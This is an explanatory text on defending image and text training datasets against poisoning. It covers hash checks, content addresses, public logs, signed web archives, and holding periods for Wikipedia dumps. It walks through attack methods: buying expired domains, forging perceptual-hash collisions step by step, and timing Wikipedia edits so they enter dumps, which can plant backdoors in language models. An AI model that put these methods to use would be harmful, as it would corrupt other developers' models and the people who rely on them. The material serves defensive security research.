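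MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out in 2023, after the first version of the poisoning paper, without cryptographic hashes. CommonPool, released the same year, had a hash for every image, and Gadre and colleagues cite the poisoning paper as the reason. Their team included Beaumont and other contributors to LAION's datasets, so they may have been unusually aware of the problem.

When LAION reissued LAION-5B in 2024, it used hashes of known links and images, supplied by child-protection organisations, to find the rows it had to remove. This is the reverse of an integrity check, which keeps an image if its hash matches.

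These older indexes are still in use. The large download described in the previous section, under way in April 2026, was of DataComp. The captions released with *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* also depend on images from earlier datasets, which users can match by URL or file hash, among other keys. Unlike matching by URL, matching by a hash computed from the downloaded file also checks the file's integrity.

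### Is this a new attack if the defence is standard?

Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper by Carlini and colleagues for its concrete demonstration and measurements, but they had a serious reservation. They expected an attack paper either to defeat existing defences or to reveal a weakness that researchers had overlooked, and thought this one did neither because split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity protection is missing.

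Carlini and colleagues agreed about the condition but replied that it applied to every large dataset released in the previous decade. They compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Prepared statements are a complete defence against SQL injection, but the attack still matters because programmers don't always use them.

The reviewers are right that the paper breaks no cryptography, but the evidence mostly supports the reply about how people build datasets in practice. The two datasets in the study that already had hashes contained only 60,000 and 100,000 images, and most people who downloaded them ignored the hashes. CommonPool, a later and larger dataset, also came with hashes, but publishing them did not make anyone check them.

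The comparison with SQL injection is less convincing, because a programmer who uses prepared statements gives up almost nothing, while a client who checks hashes may lose a large part of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this in the same reply, reporting that LAION made its hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Some clients may therefore skip the check deliberately, and better publicity for the attack would not necessarily change that.

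### Using the hash as the address

An index can also use a file's hash as its address. Unlike an ordinary URL, which identifies a location, this *content address* is computed from the file and can refer only to that file. The client requests the file with that hash from an archive, then recomputes the hash to verify what it received. An attacker who buys the domain where the file first appeared gains no control over the result.

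The index of The Stack v2, a dataset of source code released in 2024, lists identifiers from Software Heritage, an archive of publicly available code. Clients download the files from the archive instead of the websites where programmers first posted them. If a programmer deletes a project or a stranger takes over the account, the archived file stays the same.

The identifiers are based on SHA-1, which has the same kind of weakness as MD5. Someone who designs two files together can give them the same hash, but nobody knows how to make a new file that matches the hash of an existing one. A client that doesn't recompute the hash is also trusting the archive to return the right file.

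Content addressing still requires someone to store the file and be willing to distribute it, which the curators of large image datasets have avoided. If nobody has a copy of an image, its hash can't be used to retrieve it. For images that exist only on their original websites, the closest substitute for a content address is a URL paired with a hash.

### Public logs of datasets

Neither content addresses nor file hashes protect a client that received a bad index. A compromised curator could give most people the normal version and send one company a version with different captions and matching hashes. Each client's checks would succeed, so no client would have reason to suspect that others had a different version.

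Carlini and colleagues suggest borrowing *certificate transparency* from web security. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website, but the companies that issue them sometimes make mistakes or get hacked. Issuers therefore record certificates in public logs whose entries can't be changed or removed. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they didn't request.

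A log for datasets would record the rows (url_i, c_i, h_i) that a curator distributes. It could record them compactly in a *Merkle tree*, which is built by hashing every row, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until a single hash is left. That last hash depends on every row, so two clients can confirm that they have the same index by comparing one short string. A client that needs only part of the dataset can verify a single row with the hashes along its path through the tree, about 29 of them for the 408 million rows of LAION-400M.

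The log would make it hard to give different people different versions of an index without leaving evidence, though it would not prove that the index is harmless. Carlini and colleagues think it could also help people find and remove wrong captions and expired URLs over time. They propose similar logs for centralized datasets and for download software, since a client could receive a doctored copy of the downloader.

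The table compares what these measures do, assuming that clients use them properly.

| Attack | Hash of each file | Content address | Signed index | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buys a domain after the curator has hashed the files | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Someone alters a copy of the index on another site | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Exposes it |
| A compromised curator gives clients different indexes | No effect | No effect | No effect | Exposes it |
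| The file was already malicious when the curator hashed it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A signature or log alone doesn't protect against expired domains, because the URLs in an authentic index can still return new content. The index must also contain hashes of the image files so that downloaders can detect changes.

### What governments recommend

The US National Security Agency now recommends the hash check in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance it published in May with other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies describe split-view poisoning by name and treat it as a realistic threat even from attackers with few resources.

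"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" recommends that curators publish cryptographic hashes of all the raw data their datasets refer to, and that clients check these hashes during the download and discard any data that doesn't match. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly recommends hash verification as a basic integrity check on web downloads in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, its report on attacks against machine learning.

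The agencies' May 2025 guidance goes further and tells curators to download the data again from time to time. If a file has changed, the curator should make sure the new version is clean, and remove the row or flag it for review. This could work for a small dataset, but in LAION-400M, where nearly half the images had changed within a year by a strict measure, people could review only a tiny sample. A malicious server could also evade the curator's check by showing the curator the old picture and everyone else a new one, though the client's own check would catch the change.

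The agencies also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious when they publish it. This is meant to cover files that were malicious from the start, which hashes can't detect. The agencies don't explain how a curator could establish this for billions of images, and they concede that filtering at this scale is best-effort.

The NSA and its partners advise organisations to sign a dataset when they take it in and, where feasible, to store it in a signed database that only allows additions. Permanently cropped or resized images should be stored as separate entries, with a note of the change. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if verification fails. These steps prevent tampering inside the organisation, but they would also preserve a poisoned image if the client didn't check it when downloading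 it.

A dataset from a general web crawl has no trusted original to hash, because no curator has examined its pages. For such datasets, the agencies suggest looking for agreement between sources instead of checking hashes. For example, an organisation might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The agencies tell organisations that lack the resources to vet this data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

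## Harmless changes that make hash checks fail

A cryptographic hash check rejects any file that differs from the one the curator hashed, whatever the reason. Suppose the walking club had kept its domain but moved its website to a new host that compresses photographs. The lighthouse photograph would look the same to visitors, but the file would contain different bytes. A client that checks hashes would discard it, just as it would discard the attacker's image of a ferry.

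The hashes also don't show how much the picture has changed, because the SHA-256 hashes of any two different files differ in about half of their bits, whether the files are the original lighthouse and its compressed copy or the lighthouse and the ferry. Resizing, cropping, adding a watermark, uploading a sharper version, and removing the camera's date and location from the file all make the check fail. Some servers send the same picture in different formats to different programs, so a hash can fail even when nobody has changed the stored image. Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file would help when only the metadata has changed, but compression usually changes the pixels too.

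### How much data a strict check discards

Carlini and colleagues measured the loss for CC-3M, because they had the raw images from its first download in 2018. They compared these with their own download of the same URLs in 2023.

| CC-3M images | Number | Share of the 2018 images |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online, with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

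Link rot accounts for 0.4 million of the lost images, which clients lose with or without hash checks. The hash check discards another 1.8 million, or 62% of the images that a client could still download. In their reply to the conference reviewers, Carlini and colleagues wrote that hashes make CC-3M three times smaller, but this figure includes link rot. The checked dataset is about 2.6 times smaller than an unchecked download in 2023.

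These losses built up over five years, so a client that downloads a newer dataset should lose less. If the surviving images had changed at a steady pace, about 18% of those still unchanged would have changed each year, but the team compared only two dates, so the real pace could have been quite different.

### How many of the rejected images were usable

The CC-3M comparison doesn't show how many of the 1.8 million changed images still matched their captions. Some were probably the same photographs at a different size, while others may have been logos, advertisements or new pictures.

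Carlini and colleagues studied such changes in PubFig and FaceScrub, the two face datasets that already had hashes. The analysis appears only in the first version of their paper. They found that 52.4% of the PubFig images and 29.4% of the FaceScrub images they downloaded no longer matched their hashes. They then ran a face classifier on the changed images, and it recognised the right person in 46.8% of those from PubFig and 88.2% of those from FaceScrub.

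Multiplying these rates gives the share of each download that a strict check would have thrown away for no good reason:

| Share of downloaded images | PubFig | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matches | 47.6% | 70.6% |
| Changed, but the classifier recognises the person | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| Changed, and the classifier does not | 27.9% | 3.5% |

In both datasets, about a quarter of the downloaded images failed the check but still looked usable. Nearly all the rejected FaceScrub images were fine. Slightly more than half of the rejected PubFig images may have been useless, perhaps because the dataset is four years older and more of its websites had put something else at the old address.

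The classifier may fail to recognise a person in a small or badly cropped photograph that would still be good training data. It would also accept a malicious image of the right person, such as one with a backdoor trigger in the corner.

If the two recognition rates also held for CC-3M, between 0.8 and 1.6 million of its 1.8 million changed images would be usable. This is a rough estimate, because celebrity faces are not typical web images and a caption can describe much more than who is in the picture.

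### Accepting near matches

A client could keep many of these images by using a perceptual hash, which changes little when an image is resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes one called pHash. Other common ones are Facebook's PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, which the companies developed to recognise known illegal images, mainly of child abuse.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, explain how NeuralHash works:

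1. The program shrinks the image to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. A neural network turns it into a vector z of 128 numbers that describe its visual features. During training, the network learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image.
3. The program multiplies z by a fixed matrix B to get 96 numbers.
4. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0, which gives a hash of 96 bits.

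Compressing a photograph moves z only slightly, so few of the 96 numbers change sign. The other three functions don't use neural networks. pHash and PDQ encode the broad pattern of light and dark across the whole image, while PhotoDNA divides the image into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each cell.

Let P be the perceptual hash function and D the distance between two hashes, which for a binary hash is the number of bits that differ. The client accepts the downloaded image x_i' if

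D(P(x_i'), P(x_i)) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that the client chooses. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, set theirs by comparing 12,246 pairs of different photographs and taking the smallest distance they found. This gave 12 of 64 bits for pHash, 92 of 256 for PDQ and 17 of 96 for NeuralHash.

Perceptual hashes wouldn't recover every harmless image. In 2026, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reported that NeuralHash often gives different hashes to images that should share one. A client can raise τ to keep more harmless images, but this also makes attacks easier.

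A client can also accept near matches by comparing CLIP embeddings. The curator publishes the embedding of each original image, and the client keeps the downloaded image if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is high enough. A client would lose nearly half of LAION-400M at the 0.99 threshold that Carlini and colleagues used in their search for earlier attacks.

Much of this loss may not come from changes on the web. Nearly all of it had appeared by the team's first comparison, after five months, and the next four months added only 8 million images. If websites had been altering their pictures at a steady pace, that increase should have been far larger. The team may have resized or processed the images slightly differently from LAION, which would have lowered the similarity even for unchanged files. A client that compares embeddings would have to copy the curator's processing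 exactly or choose a lower threshold.

### Forging a near match

To get past a perceptual hash, the attacker needs a picture of the ferry whose hash is close to that of the lighthouse picture. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *evasion* attacks, which alter an image so that its hash no longer matches the original's, from *collision* attacks, which alter an image so that its hash matches that of a different image.

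People who want to upload banned pictures usually need evasion, because the platform blocks images on its list. A dataset client accepts only images whose hashes are listed, so a poisoner needs a collision instead. Yang and colleagues also note that an attacker can alter a forbidden image until it matches one on a list of permitted images.

A typical collision attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes the target hash P(x_i) from the published index and chooses a malicious image, such as the ferry.
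2. The attacker calculates which small changes to the ferry image would bring its hash closer to the target.
3. The attacker makes those changes, while limiting how different the picture looks.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the distance falls below τ, then serves the result at url_i.

The attacker doesn't need to have seen the original lighthouse photograph. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only the target hash, the hash function and the threshold. An index with perceptual hashes reveals the target hash, and the curator can't keep the function secret because every client needs it. Clients could choose their own thresholds privately, but an attacker can aim for a smaller distance from the target hash.

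Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash after extracting it from a Mac. They tried to alter 10,000 ordinary photographs so that each had the same hash as a picture in a set of 20,580 dog photographs. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs, after 1,190 steps on average. Most of the altered images had patches of colour that were often hard to notice.

For each photograph, the researchers targeted the dog picture whose hash was already closest. A poisoner has less choice, because each URL comes with its own hash. On the other hand, the researchers required all 96 bits to match, which a poisoner would not need if the client accepts near matches.

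Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to the poisoner's task. They drew 50 random pairs of images and tried to bring the hash of one within the threshold of the other. Their method can change large areas of an image at once instead of single pixels, which suits hash functions that measure broad patterns. They compared it with an earlier attack on PhotoDNA and PDQ, which Prokos, Fendley and colleagues describe in *Squint Hard Enough*. The table's success rates for the earlier attack are the ones Zhang and colleagues report.

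| Attack | Hash function | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | Identical hash | 90.81% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Distance below threshold | 90% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | Distance below threshold | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA | Distance below threshold | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuralHash | Distance below threshold | 92% to 98% |

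A perfect score on only 50 pairs is compatible with a true success rate of about 93%, but that would still be plenty for a poisoner. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the PhotoDNA threshold from 3,855 to 1,800, the attack still succeeded every time, though it needed about three times as many steps.

The attacker has to forge a separate image for every URL, since each has a different hash. In the CLIP experiment by Carlini and colleagues, each target required 1,000 images. Zhang and colleagues needed about four minutes per image for PDQ and half an hour for PhotoDNA at the stricter threshold, on ordinary desktop processors. A thousand forgeries would therefore take one computer about three days for PDQ and three weeks for PhotoDNA. The PhotoDNA attack by Prokos and colleagues took four hours per image on a graphics processor, or more than five months for a thousand. Perceptual hashes add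 computing time to an attack that otherwise needs only a few domain registrations, but that time has fallen quickly.

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* also describes NeuralHash collisions between photographs of different people's faces, found after only about 65,000 hash computations and with no knowledge of how the function works. This result is less worrying for datasets than it sounds, because 65,000 photographs make about two billion pairs, and the researchers could use any pair that matched. A poisoner has to match the particular hash listed for a URL, which is far less likely to happen by chance.

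*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), however, found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash fairly robust when attackers can't see inside the hash function and must keep their changes small. Neither limit applies to a poisoner, who can run the client's own software and doesn't need to fool a human. The result also concerns evasion rather than collisions.

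How well the forged images would poison a model remains uncertain. The collision experiments measured whether hashes matched but didn't include training a model on the results. Carlini and colleagues rejected perceptual hashes as a defence because of the published attacks, without testing a poisoned dataset that passed such a check. The model would still have to recognise the ferry after the changes, which seems likely when a person can still recognise it easily.

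The same kind of attack should work on embeddings. CLIP is public, so an attacker can calculate how to alter the ferry picture to move its embedding towards the lighthouse's. The altered picture could still harm a client training a new model, because that model may represent it differently from the CLIP model used in the check.

Some attacks work without a collision. To plant a backdoor, an attacker could serve the original lighthouse photograph with a small trigger in one corner. A check that tolerates watermarks may well tolerate this too. The backdoor would probably be weaker than one using mismatched pictures, because the model can learn to associate the caption with the lighthouse rather than the trigger, but the attacker could use many more images.

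### Newer ways to match images

Researchers have made perceptual hashes harder to fool in the last two years, though mostly against evasion. Yang and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate existing hash functions while limiting how much small changes to an image could alter its hash. For attacks that change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, they proved that no evasion succeeds and ruled out collisions for 95% of images. With ordinary training against attacks, the guarantees were 0.01% for evasion and 0% for collisions.

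This is the most relevant of the new defences because it covers collisions, but a poisoner has no reason to stay within the limit. In the collisions that Struppek and colleagues produced, the largest change to a colour value averaged at least 40 on the same scale. Yang and colleagues also report that their system resists practical attacks that have no fixed limit, but such experiments can't rule out a better attack.

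*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that strengthens existing neural hash functions without retraining them. The system compares many slightly noisy copies of the two images being checked and takes the majority result. It also adds an invisible pattern to each original before its owner publishes it. Across eight hash functions, this cut the success rate of evasion attacks from 98.6% to 11.8% when the attacker knew the whole system.

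The method is a poor fit for URL datasets. Sun and colleagues did not test attacks that aim for a particular hash, which a poisoner needs. A curator can't add patterns to photographs that are already on other people's websites. The comparison also uses the original image, and a client that already had it wouldn't need to download the picture.

Other recent work has similar aims. *DINOHash* presents an open-source hash, trained to resist attacks, for tracing AI-generated images. Jiang, Sun and colleagues want to stop people from disguising stolen artwork. These methods might also help dataset clients, but they would need to be tested starting with a malicious image and a hash from a real index.

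### Which mismatches to reject

After Carlini and colleagues told LAION about the attack, LAION added hashes to LAION-400M but made checking them optional. The researchers explain this by the data lost when hashes are checked, since many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Skipping the check is understandable for an individual client, because checking will certainly lose images and nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind.

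A client could reject every changed image or accept them all. It could also accept near matches, or reject changed images only if someone else has registered the domain since the curator's visit. The table compares these rules for a CC-3M download in 2023, assuming the curator hashed the original files before any attack.

| Rule | Images kept | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2.9 million | All |
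| Reject every mismatch | 1.1 million | None |
| Accept near matches | Perhaps 1.9 to 2.7 million | Forged near matches and small triggers |
| Reject mismatches only on re-registered domains | Probably close to 2.9 million | Hacked websites, malicious original owners and missed changes of ownership |

The range for near matches in CC-3M is based on recognition rates from the two face datasets, so the true number could lie outside it. The estimate for re-registered domains comes from the search for earlier attacks, which flagged only three CC-3M domains, two of them false alarms. The search skipped the smallest domains, and Carlini and colleagues didn't report how many images the three flagged domains hosted. Still, the rule would probably have discarded only a small part of the 1.8 million changed images.

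Rejecting mismatches only on re-registered domains therefore looks like the best compromise against an attacker who buys expired domains. It keeps far more data than a strict check, and the attacker can't get around it by forging a perceptual hash. But it works only if the client detects the re-registration, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who breaks into a website that still belongs to its original owner. Protecting against such break-ins would still require exact hashes for every image.

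A client could also combine the rules, requiring an exact match on re-registered domains and a near match everywhere else. The near-match test would remove many of the logos and unrelated pictures that websites put at old addresses, which is useful even without an attack. It would also force someone who hacks a website to forge each image. Carlini and colleagues call for research on more permissive checks like these. Researchers could test one fairly easily with the original CC-3M images by running it on the 1.8 million changed files, counting how many it keeps, and then trying to get forged images past it.

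## Keeping a copy of the content at crawl time

If the curator stores every file at the first visit and distributes those copies, clients don't have to choose between losing data and accepting changed files. Clients never contact the original website, so they all receive x_i, whatever has happened to url_i since. With stored copies of CC-3M, a client in 2023 could have trained on all 3.3 million images from 2018 instead of the 1.1 million that still matched their hashes.

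Carlini and colleagues describe keeping a copy of the content at crawl time as the simplest defence against split-view poisoning, but they consider it unrealistic for most web-scale datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright.

LAION-5B's images took up 240 TB, and a curator who hosted them would also pay for the traffic from every download. When a dataset contains only URLs, the original websites pay for that traffic. Meyer and colleagues point out that many of these sites belong to public institutions, which may respond to rising costs by putting less online.

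Copyright is harder to solve with money. LAION publishes only links, whereas a curator who shares the photographs is redistributing other people's work. On sites like Flickr, the copyright stays with the creator. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) warn in *YFCC100M* that researchers who collect such pictures under a general appeal to academic fair use may be violating that copyright.

### Two collections that host their images

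YFCC100M avoids the problem by including only Flickr photos and videos published under Creative Commons licences, which let others share a work under certain conditions. Thomee and colleagues selected 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos uploaded between 2004 and 2014. They released a 12.5 GB archive of metadata with links to Flickr, then began copying the media to cloud storage so that the dataset would stay intact.

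Copying of YFCC100M began right after its publication, but a few items disappeared before they could be copied, according to SIGMM Records' *Practical Guide to Using the YFCC100M and MMCOMMONS on a Budget*. The original index lists 99,206,564 photos and 793,436 videos. The public copy has 99,171,688 photos and 787,479 videos, according to *Multimedia Commons* on the Registry of Open Data on AWS, so about 0.04% of the photos and 0.75% of the videos are missing. Items could also have changed before they were copied, but all the links led to Flickr, so nobody could have replaced the pictures by buying an expired domain.

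The licences limit who can use the copy. Only 31.8% of YFCC100M allows commercial use, and 17.3% requires only credit to the photographer. Meyer and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether a model's output can satisfy a licence that requires credit, or whether derivative works created by a model trained on "share alike" pictures must carry the same licence.

Meyer and colleagues built the PD12M dataset using only images that their sources marked as public domain or CC0, a licence with no conditions. They collected about 38 million images from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist. After other filtering, they kept the 12.4 million they judged most attractive. Spawning, the company behind the dataset, keeps the images in a public storage bucket. Meyer and colleagues say they could archive the images only because they understand them to be in the public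 domain.

A captioning model wrote all of PD12M's captions from the stored images, which also makes poisoning harder, although the dataset's makers chose this method for privacy and quality. If an attacker had replaced a picture of a lighthouse with one of a ferry, the model would probably have described the ferry, so the attacker could not have used the old caption about the lighthouse. An attacker could still try to design an image that fools the captioning model.

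These collections show that hosting works when the licences allow it, but LAION-5B is about 470 times larger than PD12M. A curator who wants billions of current photographs can't get them from museums. Public-domain collections also contain too many old and Western pictures to replace a general web crawl, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge.

### Removing an image from an archive

When someone deletes a photograph from a website, it is also missing from every later download of a dataset that lists its URL. *Training Vision AI Models with Public Data* examines five open datasets of pictures and videos that users had posted online. In all five, a substantial number of items were no longer available at their original URLs, and that number grew over two and a half years. Some users had closed their accounts or made the items private, which may mean that they objected to the permanent use of their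 pictures.

If the curator hosts the images, people can no longer remove a photograph from the dataset by taking it offline. They have to find out that the dataset contains it and ask the curator to delete it. But the archive protects clients because its contents stay the same. If the curator has published a single hash for the whole archive, deleting one photograph changes that hash, and clients can't tell from the new hash whether the curator honoured a request or someone tampered with the files.

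Meyer and colleagues keep a public changelog for each item in PD12M. Anyone can flag an image for any reason, and the platform hides it immediately. After a review, the maintainers either restore the image or replace it with a similar one from about 25 million spare public-domain images. Clients who download the dataset at different times may get slightly different images, but they can find out what changed. Hiding images immediately helps with privacy complaints, but it also lets a malicious user suppress good images until someone reviews them.

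A curator could also delete the file but keep its hash. In a dataset with a Merkle tree, clients could still verify the remaining images against the original top hash, and they would see a marked gap where the deleted one had been. Anyone with a copy of the file could still confirm that it was once in the dataset.

Curators can't recall copies that other people have made. The Wikimedia Foundation deletes its Wikipedia dumps after about six months, but researchers uploaded files from one of them to a public repository as *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, so that others could reproduce studies that had used them. Those files contain only information about edits, but people can preserve the text of a dump in the same way.

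### What a web archive file records

A stored photograph doesn't show where or when the crawler found it. Web archives, including Common Crawl, therefore use WARC, a file format that keeps the details of the crawler's visit along with the content. The Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats* describes a WARC file as a series of records, each with a header and a block of content.

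When a crawler visited the walking club's website, it would write a request record containing what it asked for and a response record containing the server's complete answer. The response record for lighthouse.jpg could contain the following:

| Part | Content | Mandatory in every record |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | A unique identifier | Yes |
| Type | "response" | Yes |
| Date | The time of the capture in June 2021 | Yes |
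| Length | The size of the content block | Yes |
| Target URI | The photograph's address | No |
| IP address | The address of the server that answered | No |
| Payload digest | A hash of the image file | No |
| Block digest | A hash of the whole content block | No |
| Content block | The server's headers, followed by the image file | Yes |

ISO's standard, *Information and documentation — WARC file format*, requires only the first four header fields, so a valid WARC file may have no hashes. The format can also store DNS lookups, according to *warc 1.0*, the version of the specification published by the IIPC, a consortium of web archives. These lookups preserve some evidence of where the domain pointed at the time of the crawl.

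If the crawler returns later and finds the same photograph, it can save space by writing a *revisit* record to indicate that the content matches an earlier capture. This complicates removal requests, because deleting the original response record leaves later revisit records referring to a file that no longer exists.

A matching payload digest shows that the stored file hasn't changed since the digest was computed. As with hashes in an index, someone who replaces the file can also replace the digest beside it, and the client can detect this only if it has a separate copy of the original digest.

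Even an authentic digest doesn't show that the server sent the file, because whoever ran the crawler could have written the record by hand, with any image and any date. If the server sent different files to different visitors, the record contains only what the crawler received.

### Signed web archives

A signature adds evidence of who made the capture. Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, in *WACZ Signing and Verification*, describe a way to sign WACZ files, which are zipped packages of WARC files with an index:

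1. The software hashes every file in the package and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The archive's creator hashes the manifest and signs that hash with a private key.
3. A separate timestamp server signs the creator's signature, together with the time.

The client checks the file hashes and both signatures, and confirms that the stated creation time is within ten minutes of the timestamp. Changing a single photograph would change its hash and therefore the manifest, which would invalidate the creator's signature.

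The timestamp is optional because the specification also allows a simpler, anonymous signature that includes only a public key. This signature shows that the holder of the matching private key signed the package, but the client has to identify the holder by other means. In the fuller version, the creator signs with the private key for a domain's web certificate, such as a university library's.

This ties the creator's identity to a domain name, which can expire. Someone who bought the library's old domain could get a new certificate and sign false captures in the library's name. They could not backdate those captures without help from the timestamp server's operator, so a client that had the date of the ownership change could reject captures timestamped after it.

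Kreymer and colleagues state that the signature can't prove what a web server sent. Encrypted connections don't prove this either, because the server and the visitor share the session's secret keys, so the visitor could have forged the server's side. Website owners could sign their pages, but their servers would have to support a new protocol. Until then, the client has to trust whoever made the capture. The signing software is also unfinished. Its page on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, describes the feature as "alpha-quality" and warns that it may change.

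### Bad content in a good archive

A stored copy, like a hash, can't reveal changes made before it was created. Suppose a curator first visited harbourwalks.example in September 2023, after the attacker had bought it. The archive would contain the ferry picture with the correct date, a matching digest and perhaps a valid signature. The same problem arises for text when crawlers revisit domains that have changed owners.

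An attacker may be able to poison training data without controlling a domain, by planting text in the comment sections of other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by simulating such comments in pages from Common Crawl. They estimate a 0.13% chance that an attacker can post a comment on a randomly chosen page and that the comment survives into a language model's training data.

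Moderators may delete a planted comment or revert a bad edit, but a snapshot that a crawler took in the meantime still contains it. Frontrunning poisoning exploits this delay, and Carlini and colleagues studied how it could work on Wikipedia.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but other editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape its live site and offers dumps of all its articles instead. An attacker therefore needs to know when the dump process will reach an article.

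When Carlini and colleagues did their study in 2022, English Wikipedia produced dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole process took nearly a day, at a similar pace each time, and Wikimedia published the start time. An attacker could therefore estimate when the next dump would capture article i by adding the delay from the previous dump to the new start time:

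t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is the start of the new dump and t_0,prev is the start of the previous one. Wikipedia doesn't publish t_i,prev, the time at which the previous dump captured the article, but it does publish the time of every edit. The capture must have happened after the last edit included in that dump and before the first edit missing from it. Those two edits may be days apart for a rarely edited article, but edits to nearby articles in the same queue narrow the range. For example, if the dump included a 3:00 edit to an article earlier in the queue, it must have captured the later article after 3:00.

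The researchers fitted a straight line through these intervals to estimate each capture time. The estimates for the previous dump were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Their predictions for the next dump were mostly within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed. The predictions tended to be slightly late because the dumps were gradually getting faster.

To find out how long bad edits last, the team looked at every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversals by searching the edit comments for phrases editors use when undoing a change, then measured the time between each reversal and the edit before it. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the preceding edit.

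An attacker who edits too early risks a reversal before the capture, while one who edits too late misses the dump. Carlini and colleagues therefore shifted all the edits by the same amount of time, a, and calculated the share that would succeed:

A(a) = average over all articles of (1 − r_i(a)) · s_i(a)

In this formula, r_i(a) is the probability that someone reverses the edit before the latest possible capture time, and s_i(a) is 1 if the attacker makes the edit by the earliest possible capture time and 0 otherwise. The best value of a gave a result of 6.5%.

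Carlini and colleagues estimated the 6.5% from past data, without editing Wikipedia. It is an average success rate, rather than a fixed share of articles on which the attack always works. At this rate, an attacker who edited 1,000 articles could expect about 65 of the edits to reach the dump. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Getting that many into a dump would take about 3,800 edits.

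In practice, Wikipedia might block someone who made thousands of bad edits in a day. The researchers also chose the best value of a with hindsight, whereas an attacker would have to estimate it from earlier dumps. On the other hand, they used cautious limits for the capture times, allowed only one attempt per article, and measured only edits that someone eventually reversed, which leaves out subtle changes that nobody notices.

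The team repeated the analysis for Wikipedias in 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias finish their dumps sooner and at a steadier pace, which makes the capture times easier to predict. Some of the low estimates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may only reflect a lack of data, because infrequent edits leave wide gaps around each capture time.

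How much this matters depends on the training data. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection. In the more recent Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) notes that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so its share of documents understates its influence. Datasets in other languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do.

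### Random order and holding periods

Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways to make frontrunning harder. Wikipedia could capture its articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when the dump would reach a particular article. If vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average and the captures are spread evenly over 24 hours, a bad edit would escape capture with a probability of

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

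The paper gives this as 89.5%. The calculation assumes that attackers don't use other accounts to repeat their edits after moderators reverse them.

Random order would not necessarily be worse than the existing system, even though roughly 10% of edits would still get through, compared with an estimated 6.5% now. The 6.5% comes from a much more cautious calculation. Half of all vandalism is still in place after five minutes, so an attacker who could predict capture times to the minute might succeed about half the time under the existing system, but better predictions wouldn't help if the order were random.

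Even so, the protection might be somewhat weaker than 89.5%, because about 10% of vandalism lasts more than a day. An attacker who edited at the start of the process would get all of the longer-lasting edits into the dump, whatever the order, and some of the shorter-lived ones.

The other remedy is to make a snapshot, hold it for a while, and apply corrections only from trusted moderators in the meantime, because otherwise attackers could make their edits during the holding period. On English Wikipedia, editors reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding the snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would reduce the surviving vandalism from about 50% to 10%.

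A holding period seems the better choice because it works even when the attacker knows the exact capture time, and a one-day delay hardly matters for a dump that comes out once or twice a month. Still, both remedies depend on someone noticing the bad edit. Attackers could choose obscure articles or languages with few moderators, or write something that looks correct to human readers but affects a model the way they want.

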